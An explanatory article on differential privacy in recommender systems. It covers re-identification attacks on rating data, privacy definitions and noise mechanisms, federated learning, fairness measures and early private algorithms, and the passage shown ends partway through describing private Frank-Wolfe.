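# Differential privacy, accuracy and fairness in recommender systems

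## How do recommenders use personal data, and what counts as private, accurate and fair?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items a particular person may want, such as films, books, songs, restaurants or jobs, from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders learn from records of what people have watched, bought, rated or clicked. These records are personal data and can expose the people they describe. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a system's output can depend on any one piece of that data. Engineers obtain it by adding random noise, which makes recommendations less accurate. The noise may also hurt some users more than others or keep users from seeing some items, so research on private recommenders is now partly about fairness.

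### From a table of ratings to a list of suggestions

The most common technique is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of many users. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Here is a small example, with ratings from 1 to 5 stars and a dash where the user has not rated the item.

| | Space epic | Spy thriller | Courtroom drama | Silent comedy |
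|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Dev | – | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Ana and Chloe liked the space epic, as Ben did, and gave the spy thriller 4 and 5 stars, so the thriller seems a good suggestion for Ben. This method is called user-based and compares rows. An item-based system compares columns instead. It finds that people who like the epic tend to like the thriller, and recommends either one to people who liked the other. Online shops produce their "customers who bought this also bought" lists by comparing columns.

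Real tables are much larger and almost empty. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, used two standard research datasets. After cleaning, 4.22% of the cells in MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings, held a rating. In their sample from Yelp, a site for reviewing restaurants and other businesses, 0.24% of the cells did.

Star ratings are explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. Services usually collect far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays and purchases. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, call implicit feedback less precise, because a click only partly indicates that the user liked the item. A blank is even less clear, since the user may have disliked the item or never come across it. With implicit feedback, the table contains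 only ones and blanks, and the system ranks the items each user has left blank instead of predicting stars.

Matrix factorisation compresses the table by giving every user a short list of numbers, called a vector, and every item a vector of the same length. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If Ben's vector is (2, 0.5) and the courtroom drama's is (0.5, 2), the prediction is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which matches the rating he gave. If the spy thriller's vector is (2, 0.6), the prediction for the blank cell is 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 stars. Nobody decides in advance what the entries stand for. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them one rating at a time until the predictions are close to the known ratings. Recommenders built on neural networks replace the multiplication with a more complex calculation, but many of them still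 keep a vector for each user and each item.

The silent comedy in the table has only one rating, from Dev. Everything the system learns about that film from behaviour comes from him, so the film's vector is almost entirely information about him. The space epic's vector combines the tastes of three people, and in a real service it would combine those of hundreds of thousands.

Most items receive few ratings. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that about 20% of the films in MovieLens account for around 65% of the ratings. The few popular items are called the head of the distribution, and the many others are its long tail. Because the head supplies most of the training data, models learn its characteristics best and recommend it disproportionately, and the resulting clicks make it even more popular. Studies define the head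 differently, which matters when comparing their results. Parsarad and Wagner count the top 20% of items, whereas Mansoury and colleagues count the most popular items that together hold roughly 20% of the ratings, which is a much smaller group.

### Scoring the suggestions

To measure accuracy, researchers hide part of each user's history, train the system on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. They commonly use three scores to measure this.

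- RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures how far predicted ratings fall from true ones: errors of 1 star and 2 stars give √((1 + 4) / 2), or about 1.58.
- Recall is the share of the hidden items that appear in the recommended list: if a user has five hidden films and a list of ten contains two of them, Recall is 2/5 = 0.4.
- NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, also rewards a high position, by dividing the credit for an item in place *i* by log₂(*i* + 1) and comparing the total with that of a perfect list: a single hidden film in third place gives 1/log₂4 = 0.5, and in first place it gives 1.

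Lower is better for RMSE, and higher is better for Recall and NDCG. The metrics can give conflicting results. If a hidden film slips from first place to tenth, Recall over ten items stays the same, but NDCG falls from 1 to 0.29. RMSE includes errors in predicted star ratings even for films that would never make anyone's list, and because it usually pools all ratings, people who rate many films have more influence on it. Suggesting something the user would have loved but had never found doesn't improve any of these scores. This biases them somewhat towards popular items, which make up most of the hidden histories.

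### What the records give away

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, almost one in eight of its customers, for contestants to train their algorithms on. It removed the names and left only ratings and dates. Netflix told subscribers on its website that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data".

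*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knows a little about a subscriber can find her record in an anonymized dataset of film ratings. The attacker knows a few films she rated, and roughly what ratings she gave and when, which a colleague might learn in conversation. A program scores every record by how well it fits this information, giving extra weight to films that few people rated. It reports a match only when the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, 99% of the records were uniquely identifiable. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Without any dates, an attacker could still identify 84% of subscribers from ratings of eight films outside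 the 500 most rated, if six of the eight were correct.

A little information can identify a subscriber because most of the ratings table is empty. Most subscribers had no close match in the dataset, even when compared only by which films they had rated, ignoring scores and dates. Less popular films account for much of this distinctiveness, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500.

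Those percentages come from a simulation in which the researchers drew the attacker's partial knowledge from the records themselves. They also tried using public ratings from the film website IMDb, whose terms of service limited their sample to a few dozen people. The program matched two of them to Netflix records, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the matches, though matches that strong are unlikely to be coincidence. They offered them as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how many IMDb users an attacker could find. One of the records revealed a full viewing history, from which the researchers could discern the person's apparent politics and make strong guesses about his religious views.

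*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that published recommendations can also leak private data, even if the operator keeps the table secret. The attacker knows part of the target's history, for example from her public reviews, and watches the public "related items" lists for those items day by day. Suppose she owns five obscure books. If a sixth book enters or climbs all five lists within a few days, the most likely explanation is that someone who owns all five has just added the sixth, and that person is probably the target because hardly anyone else owns all five.

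The amount of information the attack recovered varied considerably by site. On LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books, the researchers followed three very active users for four months, with 200 known books for each. The program made 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or 6 per user with 90% accuracy when set to be more cautious. The music service Last.fm was harder to attack because it refreshed its lists in a single batch after about four months. For one user there, 557 of 2,612 guesses were correct. The researchers could not check purchases on Amazon. They give no accuracy figure for that site, but report three cases in which the customer later reviewed the inferred item.

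For a larger test, they built a related-items system like Amazon's and ran it on samples of 10,000 users from the Netflix data. They assumed that half of each user's history was public and targeted users with at least 100 public entries. The program recovered 4.5% of those users' transactions in a month at 90% accuracy.

The share is small, but most of the recovered items would have been hard to guess. Obscure items leaked most, and the median inferred item was outside the top 1,000 that an ordinary predictor would have suggested for that user. The program was detecting traces of actual purchases. It fails completely against a person whose data the system never used, however many similar people's data the system did use. A good defence would therefore make the output look nearly the same whether or not a given person's data was included.

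### Differential privacy

A reader commenting on *You Might Also Like* (2011), Princeton CITP's blog post about the attack, suggested adding a little noise to the lists. Calandrino replied that noise would make the inferences harder, but that a cleverer attack might still work. He wanted a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and pointed to differential privacy.

Exact answers cannot give such a guarantee. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) illustrates this with a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires a 26th person and updates the average to $505,000. Each announcement looks harmless, but together they reveal that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Comparing a related-items list before and after a purchase can reveal the purchase in the same way.

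The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. (A record may be a single rating or everything that one user has contributed, and a good deal hangs on the choice.) A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), when δ = 0, one person's presence or absence in the data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means more privacy. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that a certain record is in the data by at most e^ε.

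| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | A 50% suspicion rises at most to | A 1% suspicion rises at most to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing about the record. At ε = 1, the observer may learn something, but a very unlikely guess remains unlikely. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows the observer to become nearly certain. These are upper limits for any attacker and any output, and real attacks often reveal much less. Parsarad and Wagner cite findings that one common private training method resists attacks better than several rival defences, even at high ε. These findings are useful evidence about known attacks, but they come from testing, not from the guarantee.

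The δ allows a small exception to the limit set by ε. A procedure that published each user's whole history with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million users and a δ of one in a thousand, it would expose about a thousand people. Practitioners therefore choose δ far below one divided by the number of users.

Differential privacy limits only what the output reveals because of your record, so it also doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts about people like you. If the data show that fans of one director like a certain novelist, an observer can apply that to a fan who never used the service.

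The amount of noise needed depends on ε and on how much one person can change the result. If a service publishes how many people watched a film, adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. This maximum change is called the sensitivity of the count. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and sets the spread to the sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting that curve sideways by 1 then changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The average error is 1 viewer at ε = 1 and 10 viewers at ε = 0.1. An error of 10 is negligible for a film with 50,000 viewers, but it makes the published count for a film with eight viewers mostly noise.

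Recommenders release many numbers at once, so the choice of noise matters. A user who has watched 300 films changes 300 counts by 1 each. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), Laplace noise has to be scaled to the L₁ sensitivity, which is the sum of the changes, here 300. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has to be scaled to the L₂ sensitivity, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here that is √300, about 17, and it is multiplied by a factor that grows as ε and δ shrink. With hundreds or millions of numbers to protect, as in training a model, Gaussian noise is usually much smaller, but it requires a δ above zero.

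Two properties make the definition practical for recommenders. One is composition, which lets an operator calculate how privacy losses from repeated releases add up. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) explains that, in the simplest version, two procedures that each guarantee (ε, δ) together guarantee (2ε, 2δ). This is why people speak of a privacy budget. By this arithmetic, a service that refreshed its related-items lists every day at ε = 0.1 would reach ε = 36.5 in a year, and e^36.5 has sixteen digits. Simple addition greatly overstates the loss, so engineers use programs called privacy accountants to compute tighter totals. Even so, frequent updates add a lot of privacy loss, and in 2011 Calandrino and colleagues regarded a differentially private recommender that keeps updating as an open problem.

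The other property is post-processing. Once an output meets the guarantee, further computation cannot weaken it unless it uses the raw data again. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the formal lemma, in which (ε, δ) stays the same. An operator can therefore round noisy counts, sort them, or reorder a list built from them to make it fairer, without weakening the guarantee. If the reordering uses people's actual histories again, the lemma no longer applies.

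NIST, the US standards agency, noted in guidelines finalised in March 2025 that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, but that a lack of standards still makes it hard to judge what vendors promise. Privacy protection can also be hard to compare across studies of recommenders. Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same ε need not mean the same protection when one system adds noise to each user's data and another adds it during training.

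### Fairness to users, items and makers

A recommender serves several parties that want different things from it. Roy and colleagues distinguish between fairness to consumers, who receive the recommendations, fairness to providers, who supply the items, and attempts to be fair to both at once.

The simplest measure of fairness for users is the user gap, the difference in average accuracy between two groups of users. If people with long histories get an average NDCG of 0.40 and people with short histories get 0.30, the gap is 0.10. Researchers may define the groups by gender, age, how much people use the service, or taste. Parsarad and Wagner group users by taste, calling them niche if popular items make up less than half of their history and blockbuster if popular items make up more than 85%.

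Recommenders can be less accurate for some users than for others even before anyone adds privacy noise. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Kowald, 2024) brings together several years of experiments in which users with little interest in popular items received less accurate recommendations than users who prefer popular items.

Besides accuracy, groups can differ in popularity lift, which measures how far a system shifts a group towards popular items. Researchers subtract the average popularity of the items in the group's history from that of the items recommended to it, then divide the result by the history's average. If an average of 10% of users had watched each film in a group's history, and 25% had watched each recommended film, the lift is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.5. A lift of zero means that the recommendations are as popular, on average, as the group's past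 choices, and a negative lift means that they are less popular. Kowald also found that recommendation algorithms amplified popularity more strongly for female users.

A small user gap can be misleading. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) point out in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* that equal averages can conceal opposite gaps. For example, a job site might serve women better on administrative posts and men better on managerial ones, and the differences would cancel out. They also note that equally poor rankings satisfy parity just as well as equally good ones. This second weakness matters a great deal when noise is added. If noise lowered the scores of the two groups above from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.05, the gap would shrink by nine tenths, but both groups would be worse off.

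Fairness to items and the people who make them depends on exposure, which is how often an item appears and how near the top. Taturyan and colleagues weight each position and add up the weights an item collects. With the discount that NDCG uses, a film in first place on 100 lists collects 100 points, and one in tenth place on the same lists collects 29. Parsarad and Wagner use a cruder measure, which they call deviation from producer fairness. It is the share of head items that appear on at least one list minus the same share for tail items. If 90% of head items and 30% of tail items appear, the result is 0.6. This measure counts a film on one list the same as a film on ten thousand, so it can be near zero even when exposure is very uneven.

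Fairness to items is also not quite the same as fairness to their makers. A studio with one hit and twenty rarely recommended films may still get plenty of exposure in total. On dating sites, or when employers search for candidates, the items are people, and Mansoury and colleagues observe that unequal exposure can then amount to discrimination.

These aims conflict. Parsarad and Wagner remark that a recommendation that is fair to users can be unfair to the provider in some way. A blockbuster user mostly wants popular films, so giving obscure films equal room on her list makes it worse for her, while the same change might help both sides on a niche user's list. The two user measures can also conflict. Popular items are safe guesses, so reducing a group's popularity lift to zero may make its recommendations less accurate. People also disagree about whether fair exposure means an equal share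 for every item or a share in proportion to how many people would enjoy it. None of these measures is the single correct one, and the choice between them depends on whose interests are at stake, which can't be settled with data.

A recommender that chose items at random would score well on fairness despite making poor recommendations. Its suggestions would be equally useless to every user group, so the user gap would be close to zero. With enough users, every item would be recommended to someone, so head and tail items would have equal coverage. Heavy privacy noise pushes a model roughly in this direction, so a fairness score for a noisy system means little without its accuracy score.

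## What does a differential privacy guarantee cover in a recommender?

The parameter ε limits how much an output can depend on one record, so its meaning depends on what counts as a record and on who sees which output. Two recommenders can therefore both run at ε = 1 and protect their users very differently. For example, one film service might hide a single rating from outsiders who study its recommendations, while another might hide each person's entire history, even from the service itself.

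### One interaction or a whole history

In a recommender, a record is usually one interaction, such as Ben's rating of the space epic. *RecPS* (2025), which scores how exposed a recommender's users are, starts from this definition. Interaction-level privacy means someone who sees the output learns little about whether Ben rated that one film. User-level privacy treats everything Ben has contributed as a single record, so the output would be almost as likely if he had never joined.

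Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited*, observe that most earlier work on the problem gave useful guarantees only for single ratings. They consider user-level privacy, which covers all of a person's ratings, both harder to achieve and more practical. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, explain that user-level privacy matters because one person's ratings tend to be correlated and can together act as a fingerprint. The attack on the Netflix data tolerated wrong ratings, so hiding any one rating would have done little to prevent it.

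An interaction-level guarantee gives a whole history only a little protection. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) used a version of MovieLens in which the average user has 95 positive interactions, meaning ratings of 4 or 5 stars. Deleting one interaction changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. These factors multiply, so deleting all 95 can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(95ε). If ε = 1 for each interaction, the guarantee for the whole history is only ε = 95, which allows a factor of e^95, a number with 42 digits.

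A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further, because the allowed exceptions also grow with each deletion. With ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the limit on δ passes 1 at the fifteenth deletion, and from there the calculation guarantees nothing.

These are worst cases, but an operator who relies only on this argument to prove an ε of 1 for the whole history must run each interaction at about ε = 0.01. For someone with 950 films, each interaction would need about ε = 0.001. Designers of user-level systems therefore often cap how many interactions each person can contribute, which discards some of the heaviest users' data.

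*RecPS* gives each user the average risk score of her interactions, to avoid overestimating the risk for people with long histories. That may be a sensible way to rank users, but the average can't be used as a limit on what a whole history reveals. Someone with 1,000 interactions can have the same average as someone with ten, while her whole history reveals far more about her.

The protected unit can differ between two models in the same experiment. DP-SGD, the private training method that Parsarad and Wagner use, limits how far each training example can move the model and then adds Gaussian noise. An example is usually one interaction in matrix factorisation, but a user's whole history in an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct that history. Parsarad and Wagner test both kinds of model. If they trained each in the usual way, the same ε protects one rating in matrix factorisation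 and a user's entire history in the autoencoder.

### Where the noise enters and whom users must trust

Parsarad and Wagner distinguish three places to add noise: the training data, the training process and the finished recommendations. Roy and colleagues instead divide the field by whether users trust the service. In the central model, users trust the service to collect everyone's data and apply differential privacy itself. The local model is for users who don't trust the service, and each user's device randomises the data before sending it.

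| Where the noise enters | Who sees the raw data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's data, on her own device | Nobody else | Every user adds separate noise, so the total is large |
| Training | The operator | Users must trust the operator with everything |
| Each finished list | The operator | The privacy loss grows with every list |

Parsarad and Wagner point out that, with the choice in the last row, the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of queries, which can make the lists unusable. An operator can avoid this by adding noise once to the model's learned vectors and computing all later lists from the noisy vectors. Few researchers have tried this. Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2023), in *Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems*, reviewed 26 papers and found none that added noise only after training.

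Noise protects users from the operator only if it is added before the data leave their devices, as local privacy requires. A service could instead collect everyone's true history, randomise the copies and train on those, but its users would still have to trust it with the originals.

This is one reason Parsarad and Wagner warn against comparing ε between their two methods. Their local method protects each interaction from anyone who sees the user's report, including the operator, while DP-SGD protects it from people who see the trained model. At the same ε, the local method protects against more potential observers and generally needs more noise.

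### Why keeping data on the device is not enough

Federated learning seems to let users avoid trusting the operator. The service sends its current model to users' devices, and each device computes how the model should change to fit its owner's data better. The device sends back only that change, called a gradient, and the raw history stays on the device.

The gradient can still reveal a lot about Ben's ratings. In basic matrix factorisation, his device can measure a prediction error only for films he has rated, so it changes only those films' vectors. The gradient is zero for every other film, so a server that receives his update can tell from the nonzero entries which films he rated. Müllner and colleagues describe this leak in their review and cite an attack that inferred the age and gender of users in a federated recommender. No finite ε applies to such an update, because an observer who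 sees nonzero entries for a film can be certain that Ben rated it.

Devices can fix this by adding noise to the gradient before sending it, but they must also add it to the zeros. A short message about 95 films then becomes a long one about the whole catalogue. One system in the review saved bandwidth by adding noise only to the non-zero entries. This broke the guarantee because the pattern of zeros still showed which films the user had rated.

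Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidential Federated Computations* that basic federated systems do not necessarily require differential privacy and offer limited protection against a malicious provider. They work at Google, which has used federated training for its phone keyboard models for years. In its older system, the server could directly access what phones uploaded, so Google added noise for differential privacy and secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of many updates without seeing each one.

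*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its newer system, in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form. The server can decrypt the data only inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the operator can't look into. Each phone ties its upload to a public list of permitted programs, and only those programs can get the key. Outsiders can read the programs and check that they add enough noise. Under the old system, a phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone but couldn't check what the server did.

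The data now leave the phone, but users have a guarantee that outsiders can verify. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English typing model from the new system used about a third as much privacy budget, measured on a related scale called zCDP, as the model it was meant to replace. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions stayed about the same.

The new design also changed whose data the model learned from. When Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese model on the old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and the system was more likely to choose phones that were available more often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally.

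*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, describes the change as shifting users' trust from the operator to the hardware and the auditable code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security weaknesses, including side channels (indirect clues such as how long a computation takes). One advantage of federated learning, according to the guide, is that each person's data are already together on their device, which makes the whole user a natural unit to protect.

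### Randomised response for one user

Randomised response, the simplest local method, shows how much noise a given ε requires. Each user's history is represented as a yes-or-no answer for each film. The user's device reports each answer truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise flips it. At ε = 1, each answer has a 73.1% chance of being reported truthfully and a 26.9% chance of being flipped. A reported "yes" is then e times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, which is the maximum ratio that ε = 1 allows.

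The film dataset used by Müllner and colleagues contains 3,533 films, so a user with 95 positives has 3,438 blanks. About 69 of her positives remain, but 26.9% of her blanks, about 925 films, become false positives. Her report therefore lists roughly 994 films, of which 7% are true positives.

The operator knows how often reports are false, so it can correct for this when it adds up many of them. With the 6,038 users in this dataset, the estimated audience of a film would still be off by about 60 people on average. That error is small for a popular film but large for one with a small audience. A trusted operator adding Laplace noise to the true count at ε = 1 would be off by 1 on average.

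This noise hides only single films. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a report came from a particular 95-film history or an empty one. Each of the 95 answers gives only a little evidence, but together they typically make the report about e^44 times as likely under the true history as under the other. Someone who already suspects a history can therefore use the report to confirm it, even though 93% of the films in the report are false.

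Almost a thousand positives per user also make training slow. To save computation, Müllner and colleagues follow earlier work and sample only one blank for each positive. In our example, 95 blanks go through the randomiser instead of 3,438, and about 26 of them become false positives. The report now lists about 95 films, and 73% of them are real.

The flipping probabilities are the same as before, but the guarantee no longer holds at ε = 1. Two users might have the same 94 positives, except that one also liked a certain documentary. Her report includes the documentary with probability 0.731. The other user's report includes it only if the program picks it as one of 94 blanks out of 3,439 and then flips it, which happens with probability 0.0074. The ratio is about 99, but ε = 1 allows only 2.7, so the real ε for a single film is at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

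With the shortcut, the length of the report also reveals roughly how many films the user actually liked. The expected length is exactly that number, and the report is usually within about a dozen of it, so anyone who sees the reports can easily tell a light user from a heavy one. When every blank can flip, the random variation in length is much larger.

Parsarad and Wagner give the standard probability for false positives but also write that their method perturbs only positive feedback. Taken literally, that would be worse than sampling. If blanks never turned into positives, every film reported as positive would be a true positive, and no finite ε would hold. Despite both problems, these experiments still measure how recommenders react to noisy data, but their accuracy figures for a stated ε may be too optimistic, because randomising every blank would add many more false positives.

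### Why a personal list cannot be private from everyone

A good recommendation list reflects its owner's taste, so anyone who sees it can learn something about that taste. Suppose a service publishes everyone's lists, and there are 100 kinds of taste, each with its own best list. The service gives people of every taste the right list with the same probability, *p*. Under user-level privacy at ε = 1, changing one user's taste can change the probability of any list by a factor of at most e. Each of the 99 wrong lists for that user would be the right one if they had a different taste, so the service must give them each wrong list with probability at least *p*/e. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so *p* is at most e / (e + 99), or about 2.7%, compared with 1% for choosing a list at random.

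Jain and colleagues reach the same conclusion about publishing a whole table of predicted ratings. If each user's predictions can depend only slightly on that user's own ratings, the predictions will be trivial and inaccurate.

A user already knows their own taste, so a service could stop hiding it from them and protect only other people's data. Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) proved in *Personalized Social Recommendations* that even this narrower protection can fail when a recommendation depends on a few other people. They studied services that suggest a person or product using only a network of links, such as friendships and purchases. If a user has one friend and the service recommends whatever the user's friends buy, the recommendations reveal that friend's purchases.

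When a social network suggests a friend, accuracy can be measured as the expected score of the suggestion divided by the highest possible score. The score might be the number of friends that you and the suggested person have in common. An accurate service must usually pick one of a few high-scoring candidates, which leaves almost no probability for each of the millions of others. But changing a few links could make one of those unlikely candidates the best one, and an accurate service would then have to pick that candidate often. If this takes *t* changes, differential privacy lets the candidate's probability grow by a factor of at most e^(εt). When *t* is small, the service can't be accurate on both versions of the network.

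The formula for this limit is

accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / (n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt)),

where *n* is the number of candidates and *k* is how many of them score more than (1 − c) times the best score. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give an example with 400 million candidates, c = 0.99, k = 100, t = 150 and ε = 0.1. No algorithm can then guarantee an accuracy above 0.46.

The limit is much lower for people with few links. Linking a stranger to all ten friends of a person and adding two more links is enough to make the stranger that person's best match, so *t* is at most 12. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit falls from 0.46 to about 0.01. For suggestions based on common friends, the smallest ε that allows reasonable accuracy is roughly the natural logarithm of the network's size, divided by the person's number of friends. In a network of 400 million people, that is about 1 for a person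 with 20 friends and about 4 for a person with five.

The three researchers also tested two real networks, using public links as stand-ins for private ones and leaving the recipient's own links unprotected. They used the exponential mechanism, a standard private method that picks each candidate with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. One network recorded votes in elections for Wikipedia administrators, and its 7,115 users had 28 links each on average. The other was a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts, which followed about five others on average.

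At ε = 1, 45% of the Wikipedia users got an accuracy below 0.1, although a few got more than 0.9. On Twitter, 98% got less than 0.01. The formula shows that 95% of the Twitter users must get less than 0.03 from any private method that uses common neighbours. Even at ε = 3, 79% must get less than 0.3. The least connected users got the lowest accuracy, and Machanavajjhala and colleagues point out that these users probably have the most to gain from good recommendations.

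These results all concern guarantees that protect a single link. If a service instead hides all of a person's links, changing every link of two people counts as only two changes. Reasonable accuracy then requires an ε of at least about half the natural logarithm of the number of people in the network, or roughly 10 for 400 million people.

These limits apply to recommendations based entirely on a network of links, and they don't rule out private collaborative filtering. When thousands of people's ratings shape a popular film's vector, a little noise is enough to hide any one of them. The silent comedy that only Dev has rated is more like the case of the single friend, because only his rating shapes its vector and hiding it takes much more noise.

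### Joint differential privacy

Most research on user-level privacy in collaborative filtering therefore uses a weaker definition called joint differential privacy. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for systems that suggest an action to each player in a game, such as a route to each driver. A good route depends on the driver's destination and so reveals it to anyone who sees the route, but the routes given to other drivers don't have to reveal it.

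For a recommender, write *dᵢ* for everything user *i* has contributed, D₋ᵢ for everyone else's data, and M₋ᵢ for the recommendations that everyone except *i* receives. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy if, for every user *i*, every pair of possible histories *dᵢ* and *dᵢ*′, every D₋ᵢ and every set S of possible outputs for the other users,

Pr[M₋ᵢ(dᵢ; D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(dᵢ′; D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ.

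The only change from the ordinary definition is that the guarantee for user *i* does not cover her own recommendations, which can depend on her data to any degree.

Matrix factorisation suits this definition well. The operator learns the item vectors from everyone's ratings and adds noise to them, so the vectors satisfy ordinary differential privacy and could be published. The operator then computes each user's vector from the noisy item vectors and that user's own exact ratings, without adding more noise. Chien and colleagues use this approach in their private version of alternating least squares, a common training method. Ben's ratings can affect Chloe's list only through the noisy item vectors, so her list reveals little about him.

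The protection holds even if all the other users pool their recommendation lists to learn about Ben. This matters because an attacker can open any number of fake accounts, which the system treats as other users. Joint differential privacy also composes like ordinary differential privacy, so an operator can keep a running total of the privacy loss as it updates the model.

Even here, the meaning of ε varies between papers. Jain and colleagues follow the definition above, which compares any two histories a user might have. Chien and colleagues compare a user's history with no history at all. Replacing one history with another takes two of those steps, a removal and an addition, so ε = 1 in Chien and colleagues' definition may correspond to ε = 2 in Jain and colleagues'. This difference is much smaller than the one between protecting a rating and protecting a user, but it can distort a close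 comparison of two algorithms.

Joint differential privacy does not limit what Ben's own list of recommendations reveals about him. If he watches films about a medical condition and the service recommends more of them, anyone who sees the list can guess that he has the condition, however small ε is. That includes a relative who shares his account or a company that receives his recommendations to choose advertisements. Kearns and colleagues say the guarantee lasts as long as the user doesn't make his own output public.

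The definition doesn't protect Ben from the operator either, since it covers only what other users receive. In the usual central version, the operator holds all his ratings. His device could compute his vector and his list, which would keep the list private, but his ratings would still have to contribute to the item vectors. To hide the ratings from the operator as well, the system would need local noise, secure aggregation with noise, or trusted hardware.

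## How much accuracy does the guarantee cost?

The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how many people rate each item and how efficiently the algorithm uses noise. For a few hundred popular films rated by tens of thousands of people, recommendations with user-level privacy can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. For full catalogues, they were still much less accurate in 2023, though better algorithms had narrowed the gap considerably since 2009.

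### The Netflix Prize algorithms

Netflix's contest offered a million dollars for an algorithm with an error 10% lower than that of the company's own system, Cinematch, which had an RMSE of about 0.95 stars. In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009), Mironov and McSherry adapted several of the contest's leading algorithms to differential privacy, and the private versions were still more accurate than Cinematch.

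They split each algorithm into a learning phase and a recommendation phase. The learning phase adds up statistics from everyone's ratings and adds noise to the totals. The recommendation phase combines those noisy statistics with one person's exact ratings to predict what she will like. Jain and colleagues point out that the goal of this earlier work was already joint differential privacy, which Kearns and colleagues didn't define until 2012.

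The learning phase begins with each film's average rating. Noise can ruin the average of a film with few ratings, so the algorithm mixes in imaginary ratings at the overall average. Suppose a film has four ratings of 5 stars, the overall average is 3.6, and the noise adds 6 stars to the film's total. The plain average becomes 26 / 4 = 6.5 stars, which is impossible. With ten imaginary ratings of 3.6, it becomes (26 + 36) / 14 = 4.4, compared with 4.0 without noise. The imaginary ratings reduce the effect of the noise, but they also reduce the effect of the film's real ratings.

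Next, the algorithm subtracts the averages and builds a table with a row and a column for every film. Each cell records whether people who rated one film above average tended to do the same for the other. After the algorithm adds noise to the cells, the operator can run an ordinary nearest-neighbour or factorisation method on the table without weakening the guarantee, because the method only post-processes the noisy data.

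Mironov and McSherry measured their recommender's accuracy in experiments but did not prove an upper limit on its error. An operator therefore couldn't use their results to predict the accuracy with more films, fewer users or a smaller ε.

### Private Frank-Wolfe

Jain and colleagues proved the first useful limit of this kind for user-level privacy. Their method adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation technique, and builds the table of predicted ratings in layers. Each layer combines one pattern of taste, such as liking action films and disliking costume dramas, with a number for how strongly it applies to each user.

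Each round adds one layer:

1. For every user, the program computes the errors of the current predictions on the films she has rated. It scales her predictions down if they are too large, so that nobody can have more than a fixed influence.
2. The operator combines everyone's errors into a film-by-film table, adds Gaussian noise to every cell, and extracts the strongest pattern.
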